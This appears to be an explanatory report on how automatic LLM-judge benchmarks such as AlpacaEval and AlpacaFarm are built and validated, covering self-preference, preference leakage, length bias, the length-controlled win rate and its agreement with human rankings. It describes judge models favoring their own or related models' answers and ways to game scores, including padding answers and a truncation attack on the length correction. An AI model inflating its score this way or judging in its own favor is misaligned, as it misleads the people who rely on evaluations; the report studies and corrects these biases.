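A public leaderboard has no such control, because developers can train on whatever they like. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five systems. GPT-4 Turbo was the reference in each case, so its own win rate is 50% by definition and the table leaves it out:

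| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges produced the same ranking. Neither Claude nor Mistral Large ranked its own answers above GPT-4 Turbo's, and Mistral Large also ranked Claude's answers above its own.

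The win rates still show signs of self-preference. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, while the other three models gained about 7 points on average from the same change of judge. Claude gave itself 2.9 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, although it lowered the other three by an average of 5.6. Each judge favored itself by roughly 6 to 8 points relative to the others. The ranking stayed the same because most of the five models were further apart than that, but models with closer scores could easily change places.

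In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also supplies the reference answers. If it favors its own answers, every other model's win rate is too low. This matters little for the ranking as long as the bias lowers all the win rates about equally, but it would lower them less for a model that writes like GPT-4 Turbo.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem for families of models, where a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real quality. Later studies have tried to separate the two:

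- *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of the answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly, older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families.
- *UDA* (2025) compared each judge's rating of its own answers with other judges' ratings on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%.
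- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) asked several models to rank the same medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names changed the effect by only about 8%.

The last result matters for AlpacaEval, whose prompts already replace the models' names with neutral labels, because hiding the names evidently doesn't stop a judge from favoring text that resembles its own.

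### Models trained on the judge's answers

AlpacaEval's developers gave two reasons for not correcting self-preference. They said the effect was smaller than people might expect, and that it mostly concerned one model on the leaderboard, because fine-tuning on the judge's outputs didn't seem to raise a model's win rate as much.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the second reason directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students against one another on AlpacaEval's instructions.

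Let a be a student's win rate according to the model that taught it, and b its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The size of the favoritism is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

averaged over the two students in a pair. If two students are equally good, a score of 18% means that each teacher gives its own student about 59% and the other teacher gives that student about 41%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 18.4%, the Llama and Gemini pair scored 19.8%, and the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored only 1.4%. Results were similar with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B. Since both high scores involve Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama may have taught their students similar styles, leaving little for either judge to favor.

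The effect also depended on how closely the teacher and the judge were related, and on how the student learned. These AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are for the Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Setup | Favoritism score |
|---|---|
| Teacher and judge are the same model | 18.4% |
| Teacher is a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 20.7–26.3% |
| Teacher and judge are from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 7.6% |
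| Teacher and judge are from different series by one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.2% |
| Student learns from the judge's preference labels instead of its answers | 2.7% |
| Student only sees a few of the judge's answers in its prompt | −1.1% |

This is strong evidence against the developers' assumption. A student model trained on the judge's answers can gain a large advantage, and the bias can pass through an intermediate model. The result for preference labels is more reassuring for AlpacaFarm, because its simulated annotators choose between answers rather than write them.

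Li and colleagues have much weaker evidence that this bias distorted the real AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there than in a ranking based on human votes, and GPT-4 Turbo itself ranked one place higher. Differences that small could have many causes.

The judges seem to respond to style without recognizing its source. They did no better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers, although a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it less.

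Changing the judge's prompt didn't help either. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples worked best, lowering a measure of how lopsided its errors were from 17.8 to 7.3. This requires suitable examples for each judge, and developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

### How a shared taste became a loophole

AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first because human labelers also preferred longer answers. This was reasonable while nobody was trying to raise the score. Among ordinary answers, longer ones often contain more content, so a judge that favors them is right more often than not.

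Length becomes a weaker sign of quality once developers optimize for the benchmark, because making a model wordier is much easier than making it more capable. The judge continues to reward length even when it no longer indicates quality. Dubois and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that models could exploit the automatic judge's bias in ways that human biases would probably not allow.

They demonstrated the problem by adding one sentence to the prompts of six models. It asked for either a concise answer with all the necessary information or as much detail as possible. The raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates moved a great deal:

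| Model | Brief | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers varied by 41 points depending on how much detail the prompt requested. Claude 2.1 was almost level with GPT-4 under the standard prompt but led it by nearly 9 points when asked for more detail, even though its abilities had not changed.

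Training on preference labels lengthens answers, as it did in AlpacaFarm, so the leaderboard favored models trained this way even if their developers had not targeted it.

### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues estimate the length-controlled win rate by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choices, then removing the part of the prediction that comes from length.

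The formula is a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and turns the sum into a probability. For instruction x, the predicted chance that the evaluated model wins is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

- **Model:** θ is the evaluated model's general advantage over the reference.
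- **Length:** Δₓ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the reference answer, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's choices for this model.
- **Instruction:** γₓ measures how hard the instruction is for the reference model, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects this comparison.

The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has a diminishing effect. If φ is 0.8, a difference of one standard deviation adds 0.61 to the sum. Doubling the difference adds only another 0.16, and no difference can add more than 0.8.

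When the two answers are equally long, Δₓ is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all N instructions:

$$\text{Length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

Take a model with a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8, a standardized length difference of 1 and an instruction term of 0. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, its predicted raw win rate is

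$$\sigma(-0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.76) = \sigma(0.21) \approx 55\%$$

Setting the length term to zero gives

$$\sigma(-0.4) \approx 40\%$$

The model appears slightly better than the reference in the raw comparison, but the formula attributes that lead entirely to its longer answers.

The two models' corrected win rates still add up to 100%, as ordinary win rates do, because swapping the models reverses the sign of every term in the formula. In this example, the reference would score 45% raw and 60% controlled. The fitted formula can also predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard, even if the judge never compared them directly.

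Fitting takes two stages. The first estimates the difficulty of each instruction, using all the models on the leaderboard together. The second keeps those difficulties fixed and estimates θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores. The regression had plenty of data, with more than 120 models and 805 instructions, and the researchers used cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting.

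### The truncation attack

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the answers that are clearly better than the reference's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so a simple regression attributes the losses to length. With the length term set to zero, it predicts a high win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% without a safeguard. They then added a weak penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. The penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and barely changed the results for ordinary models.

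The safeguard is incomplete, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate. But the attack would have lowered a developer's score in this case, because the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates of 30.2% to 38.1% with their complete answers.

### How well it worked

The correction made the scores much less sensitive to requests for brief or detailed answers. These are the length-controlled win rates for the same six models:

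| Model | Brief | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The improvement was smaller for the other models. GPT-4's range fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, although its detailed answers went from winning 2.5 times as often as its brief ones to 1.6 times as often. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its win rate to that of GPT-4's standard answers.

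Correcting for length also changed the leaderboard. The win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the reference's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An open model based on Mistral, which averaged 2,616 characters and returned the best of 16 answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The largest losses were mostly among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that they had benefited from the length bias.

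Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two others that users had proposed. A length-balanced win rate averages the results for answers longer than the reference's and for shorter ones, giving both groups equal weight. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw figure by a function of the average length difference. They measured each method's sensitivity by how much scores varied across the three prompts, relative to their average:

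| Method | Sensitivity to the prompt | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced method handles truncation very poorly because a few good answers can make up half the score. Under this method, the truncated GPT-4 answers would have reached about 44%, more than the complete ones earned with length control. The length-normalized method resists truncation better and is a closer competitor to length control, but its result no longer has the properties of a win rate. The length-controlled version also matched public votes on chat models most closely.

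A model can still change its length-controlled score by changing how much it writes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then varied the limits, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At its best length, this small model scored about the same as Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model.

The regression also needs some answers from each model that are longer than the reference's and some that are shorter. If nearly all of them are longer, the data contain little evidence of how the model would do at equal length, and the formula has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. In one of its experiments, training lengthened a model's answers by an average of 1,883 characters, and the paper warns that the length-controlled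 result may be inaccurate. One possible remedy is to prompt such a model for some shorter answers and include them in the regression.

### Does the correction remove real value?

Extra length can make an answer better. The model that explained each cause of stress, for example, gave the user more information than the one that only named them. The length-controlled win rate excludes this benefit by design, because it treats any effect of length as unwanted. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption.

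Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges mainly reward the information in an answer rather than its length. They divide quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they estimate with a statistical measure of how much new content an answer contains.

To test this, they changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers and compared them with its normal ones. Repeating the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, while answers that covered the topic more thoroughly won. GPT-4 Turbo therefore doesn't favor answers just for having more words, at least when the padding is obvious.

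GPT-4 Turbo can still reward length that a reader doesn't need. In one example, where the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, it chose a long discussion of context and language, while people chose a more concise answer.

Hu and colleagues also collected human judgments of GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. They ran the comparison twice, first with AlpacaEval's normal reference answers and then with reference answers of similar length:

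| Prompt | People, normal reference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People preferred the detailed answers to the concise ones about as strongly as the automatic judge did. The judge's raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human win rates, while its length-controlled win rates were off by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterward is unreliable.

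That comparison is a little unfair, because the length-controlled win rate isn't meant to predict choices between answers of different lengths. The last column is a better test, because it comes from people comparing answers of similar length. The length-controlled figures differ from that column by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is much closer but still not very accurate.

A bigger concern is that people ranked the quality enhancement prompt above the detailed prompt with both kinds of reference, while the length-controlled win rate put it almost 5 points below. The correction seems to have removed some of the effect of real quality along with the effect of length. This may be partly because the regression had to extrapolate, if the quality enhancement prompt produced few short answers to fit.

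Human preference isn't a perfect measure of value either. AlpacaFarm's labelers often put style ahead of accuracy, and a long answer has more room for errors that a reader may miss. People's preference for detail is therefore stronger evidence that they liked the longer answers than that those answers served them better.

Hu and colleagues propose matching the answers' lengths before the judge compares them. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of GPT-4 Turbo reference answers, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and uses the set closest in length to the evaluated model's answer. Its automatic win rates were within about 1 point of the human ones on the same comparisons. The method avoids extrapolation, but it assumes that GPT-4 Turbo writes equally well at every length, and asking for a fixed number of words may make some reference answers worse.

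AdapAlpaca also helps estimate how much of a training gain is due to length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened the answers by 39 to 45%. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on AdapAlpaca, and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 8.3 and 7.0. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the reference answers were of similar length.

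Later studies of length bias disagree partly because they define it differently. *Judging the Judges* tested padding separately from useful content. Three of its five judges, including a Llama model, favored answers with added filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter version. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five usually made the correct choice and picked the longer one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench but cautions against applying the result to other prompts and tasks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias related to length in all five of its 2026 judges. These results don't clearly show that newer judges are free of length bias, and a correction fitted to one judge may not suit another.

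For many requests, no single answer length is right. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information on the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages depending on where the user will read the answer. The paper therefore states a length limit in the instruction. Its version of AlpacaEval sets the limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Any longer answer counts as a loss, and the judge compares only the answers that comply.

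This changed the ranking considerably. On the ordinary benchmark with length control, GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 3 70B, 50% to 34.4%. With the stated limit, Llama 3 70B won 38.5% of comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo won 29.9%. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 46% of instructions, compared with 10% for Llama 3 70B. Stating a limit removes the reward for extra length without requiring a guess about what a model would have written, but it also makes obeying the limit a large part of the score.

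## Did their win rates rank the AlpacaFarm models as human labelers did?

AlpacaFarm's simulated win rates ranked ten models in almost the same order as human win rates did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge reached a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with human labelers across 22 models (this measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line). The rankings matched much better than individual simulated labels, which agreed with the human majority only 65 to 69% of the time. But both sets of models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and some win rates differed from the human ones by 8 or 9 points.

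### How unreliable labels can give a reliable ranking

Let h be a model's win rate according to people. Let a be the share of instructions on which the judge picks the model's answer and people pick the reference answer, and let b be the share on which the opposite happens. The judge's win rate is then

$$h + a - b$$

The two kinds of error partly cancel. A judge can disagree with people on 30% of instructions and still get the win rate right if a and b are both 15%. Even a large difference between a and b doesn't harm the ranking if it is about the same for every model.

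In this invented example, both judges disagree with people on 30% of instructions:

| Source of the win rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% |
| Judge with random errors | 52% | 48% |
| Judge whose errors favor model B | 52% | 57% |

Random errors shrink the gap from 10 points to 4, just as label flipping does. With 805 instructions, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the first judge would still put model A ahead about 95% of the time. The second judge gets individual labels wrong just as often, but most of its errors on model B's answers favor that model. More instructions would only make it more likely to rank the two models in the wrong order. A bias toward long answers, or toward answers from a related model, can produce such errors.

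### The end-to-end test

AlpacaFarm's main test covered training as well as judging. Dubois and colleagues ran one experiment with simulated annotators and one with people, each starting from 10,000 pairs of answers by the same fine-tuned model. In the simulation, the noisy training pool labeled the pairs and the evaluation pool compared the trained models with Davinci003. In the other experiment, people did both jobs. The researchers then ranked the methods by win rate in each experiment. The experiments were not fully independent, because the researchers tuned the human-trained models within ranges of settings found in simulation. They meant AlpacaFarm to be used this way, but the test leaves open whether searching for settings from scratch with human labels would have given the same ranking.

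Both kinds of judge also scored some existing models, including Davinci001, an older OpenAI model. These are the ten models with both scores:

| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5 | 5 |
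| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% | 6 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | 9 | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% | 10 | 10 |

Binary FeedME simply continues fine-tuning on whichever answer won each comparison. Most of the win rates have standard errors of 1.5 to 1.8 points.

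Only four of the ten models were trained twice: PPO, best-of-1,024 (through its reward model), expert iteration and binary FeedME. The other six were not trained on the preference labels, so they are identical in both experiments and test only the agreement between judges.

### The correlation by hand

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation of two rankings of n models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

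where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Two pairs of neighbors swapped places: ChatGPT with PPO, and the two fine-tuned models with each other. Each of these four models moved by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{10 \times 99} = 0.976$$

This rounds to the published 0.98. The abstract and text of the paper mention eleven methods, but ten are enough to reproduce the figure.

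Dubois and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 without the models they had not trained themselves. Six models remain, with one swapped pair:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.943$$

A random ordering of six models would match the human ranking this closely less than 1% of the time. The four methods that learned from labels ranked in the same order in both experiments, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is good evidence, but it comes from very few methods.

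Three other methods have only simulated scores. Direct preference optimization tied with PPO at 46.8%. Quark, which repeatedly trains on the model's highest-scoring answers, reached 35.6%, and binary reward conditioning, which trains on winning and losing answers marked as such, reached 32.4%. The researchers skipped human evaluation for the last two because they had done poorly during development. This was a reasonable way to save money, but the test therefore can't detect a good method that the simulator wrongly rejected.

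### What the ranks hide

The rank correlation leaves out the reference model, Davinci003, so it doesn't show whether people and simulated annotators agree on which models beat it. People preferred the answers from PPO and best-of-1,024 to Davinci003's, but the simulated annotators did not. Adding Davinci003 to the ranking at its automatic 50% puts it third in simulation and fifth with people, and lowers the correlation from 0.98 to 0.95. Best-of-1,024's human win rate of 50.7% is effectively a tie, but PPO's 55.1% is about three standard errors above 50%. A researcher using only simulation would have concluded that a small open model trained with PPO had not caught up with Davinci003, but people judged that it had.

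For choosing a training method, the gain over the starting model matters more than the position relative to Davinci003:

| Method | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Both columns show that PPO and best-of-1,024 help. Binary FeedME looked no worse than the starting model in simulation, but people found it clearly worse. Its two results differ by just under two standard errors, so the difference may be partly chance. The simulated gains don't carry over to human judges, who found PPO trained on simulated feedback no better than the starting model.

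The judges are easier to compare on the six models that were the same in both experiments. The simulator's win rates were 9.2 points higher than the human ones for GPT-4, 8.5 points higher for ChatGPT and 8.1 points lower for Davinci001. Inconsistent human labels could explain part of this, because random errors pull win rates toward 50%. Flipping 16% of the simulator's labels would move GPT-4 from 79.0% to 69.7% and Davinci001 from 24.4% to 32.6%, almost exactly the human figures. But the same noise would raise LLaMA 7B from 11.3% to about 24%, and people gave it only 6.5%, so they were apparently quite consistent when an answer was plainly bad.

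### ChatGPT's short answers

Surprisingly, people ranked the human-trained PPO model, which has 7 billion parameters, above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues think the likely reason is length. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that the comparisons would fit in the simulated annotators' prompts, and both people and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged 333 characters, and the PPO model's averaged 624 to 683 after 40 to 80 training steps. Without the limit, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% on AlpacaEval, against 44% for the PPO model.

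Length probably did hurt ChatGPT, but the AlpacaEval comparison is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the judge and the reference answers changed along with the limit. Length also can't fully explain the results. GPT-4's answers averaged 504 characters, fewer than PPO's, yet its win rate with human labelers was almost 15 points higher. LLaMA 7B wrote the longest answers, averaging 951 characters, and came last.

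A bigger problem with the length explanation is that people and simulated annotators favored long answers about equally, so short answers should have lowered ChatGPT's win rate about as much in simulation as with people. Yet ChatGPT's win rate was 14.6 points above PPO's in simulation and 2.2 points below it with people. Self-preference may have contributed, since nine of the pool's 13 annotators used GPT-4 or ChatGPT. The two PPO models were also trained on different labels, which could account for some of the difference.

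People's 2.2-point preference for PPO is within the sampling error, as are both judges' preferences between the two fine-tuned models. Dubois and colleagues reasonably treat neither swap as a major mistake. For ChatGPT and PPO, however, the disagreement about the size of the gap is more serious than the disagreement about the order. The difference in size would have remained even if a few more human votes had put ChatGPT ahead and raised the correlation to 0.99.

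### The demo instructions

Both experiments in the end-to-end test used the 805 public instructions. To check that these instructions gave the same results as real queries, the researchers compared simulated win rates on them with those on 200 queries from the public Alpaca demo and found an r² of 0.97.

Simulated annotators scored both sets, so this check doesn't test whether people would agree with either result. If the annotators overrated a model for its long answers, they would probably do so on both sets, and the results would match just as closely.

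The published version of the paper also gives a Spearman correlation for this check, which is lower, at 0.90. Dubois and colleagues compared 11 systems, so a correlation of 0.90 means the squared rank differences add up to about 22, compared with only 4 in the end-to-end test. Changing the instructions therefore disturbed the order more than replacing every simulated label with a human one did. The small sample is probably the main reason. With 200 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and several of the AlpacaFarm models are closer together than that. Swaps between such models hardly affect the r², which depends mostly on the large gaps between the strongest and weakest systems.

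### AlpacaEval's 22 models

AlpacaEval's developers ran a simpler test of their first GPT-4 judge. They took the 22 models that people had already compared with Davinci003 and had GPT-4 compare the same answers. They retrained nothing, so only the judge changed. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.94.

With 22 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.86 to 0.98. This is a little too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are unrelated. Thirteen of them came from AlpacaFarm's experiments with human-feedback methods, and AlpacaFarm has only seven such methods, so several models must be versions of the same method.

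The PyPI page calls this test arguably a better way to choose a judge than human agreement on single labels, because benchmarks are meant to rank models. However, the test requires about 18,000 human labels. The developers also acknowledge that their tests of single labels don't establish whether a win rate against one reference model is a good way to evaluate models.

### Label agreement and ranking agreement

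For their table of annotators, the developers used only nine models to compare rankings:

| Annotator | Human agreement on labels | Spearman correlation, nine models | Pearson correlation, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, first version (GPT-4) | 69.2% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with an explanation | 68.6% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 66.9% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
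| AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt | 66.4% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna's judge (GPT-4) | 65.3% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Davinci003 | 64.1% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT with a simple prompt | 57.3% | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Label agreement and rank correlation both decrease over the first five rows of the table, but the pattern doesn't hold after that. Vicuna's judge agreed with people on fewer labels than AlpacaFarm's best prompt did, yet its ranking of the models was closer to the human ranking than any other annotator's in the table. The rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with people on more labels than ChatGPT did, but its ranking was much further from the human one.

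The Vicuna judge doesn't shuffle the answers, which may explain its result. If the reference answer always came in the same position, a judge that favored one position would mislabel many pairs, but every model's win rate would shift in the same direction and the ranking would stay mostly intact.

Chance is another possible reason. With nine models, a correlation of 0.98 means one pair of adjacent models swapped places, and 0.97 means two pairs did. Vicuna's judge and AlpacaEval's differ by a single swap. The PyPI page warns that a correlation over nine models isn't very reliable, and suggests avoiding annotators below about 0.7 but not using the correlation as the main criterion. The developers seem to have followed this advice, since they made AlpacaEval 2.0's judge the default even though the mislabeled row that probably belongs to it has a correlation of only 0.78.

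Later work has also found that a judge's agreement with human labels can differ from its agreement with human rankings. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that testing a judge on single answers, without regard to which system wrote them, misses factors that affect how it ranks systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case from search-engine research. A baseline that assumed documents were irrelevant agreed with human labels less often than expected by chance, but its ranking of search systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

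Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five current models on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The comparisons involved nine chat models. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
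|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Every judge had low agreement with individual human votes, partly because each comparison had only one voter, but two of the judges reproduced the human ranking almost perfectly. On 22 of 23 pairs of chat models, they needed only 25 verdicts to find the model that people preferred. Eight of the pairs took 50 or more human votes. Consistency helps a judge when its preferences match the voters' on average.

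More verdicts did not correct the other judges. GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the human preference for 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, though it ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt it. The errors favored particular companies' models. Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models higher than voters did and Mistral's and Alibaba's lower. It ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine models, while voters ranked it seventh. The rank correlations alone could not have shown this favoritism. Han and Kim found that every judge's correlation was also consistent with random errors, because nine models are too few to tell the two apart. The same limit applies to AlpacaEval's nine-model table.

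### How a wide spread of models raises a correlation

Suppose a judge's win rates equal the human ones plus independent errors. If σ_M is the standard deviation of the models' human win rates and σ_E that of the errors, the expected Pearson correlation is about

$$r = \frac{\sigma_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

In the end-to-end test, the ten human win rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the simulated ones differ from them by about 6 points. The formula gives a correlation of 0.94, close to the actual 0.93. A judge with the same errors would reach a correlation of only about 0.45 on models whose human win rates had a standard deviation of 3 points.

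Rank correlations benefit in a similar way. A judge that recognized GPT-4 as the best of the ten models, and Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B as the two worst, but ordered the other seven at random would average a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this point about search engines, where adding systems of varied quality can inflate a correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

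AlpacaFarm's result doesn't depend entirely on the easy cases. For the six models the team trained, whose human win rates range from 38% to 55%, the formula predicts a Pearson correlation of about 0.72, but the actual figure is 0.91. The simulator scored all six lower than people did. Much of its error was therefore common to all six and didn't affect their order.

The test contains much less evidence about models that are closer still, such as two versions of PPO with slightly different settings. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested benchmarks like AlpacaEval only on pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, leaving out pairs too close for the human votes to separate. Such benchmarks could exceed a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order over the full range of models, but agreement was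 much lower on these close pairs. Developers often need this kind of comparison, where the judges did worst, because they compare successive versions of one model.

The choice of reference model may narrow the useful range further. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that a judge using a single reference ranks systems well only within certain ranges of capability, even when the overall correlation is high.

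## How well have AlpacaEval rankings matched public votes on chat models?

In 2024, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chat models had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, and correcting for response length raised it to 0.98. In 2025, on a set of 23 mostly stronger models, the length-controlled correlation fell to between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on which version of the Arena ranking was used.

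### A different kind of human judgment

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own questions, then vote for one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry formula, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

These votes differ from AlpacaFarm's crowdworker labels in almost every respect. The Arena figures come from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who studied the site's records in *The Leaderboard Illusion*:

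| | AlpacaFarm's human labels | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | At most 16 screened, paid workers | Any visitor |
| Who chooses the questions | Researchers, who fixed 805 instructions | The visitor who votes |
| Opponent | Always the same reference model | Many different models |
| Number of models | 22 | 243 (January 2024 to April 2025) |
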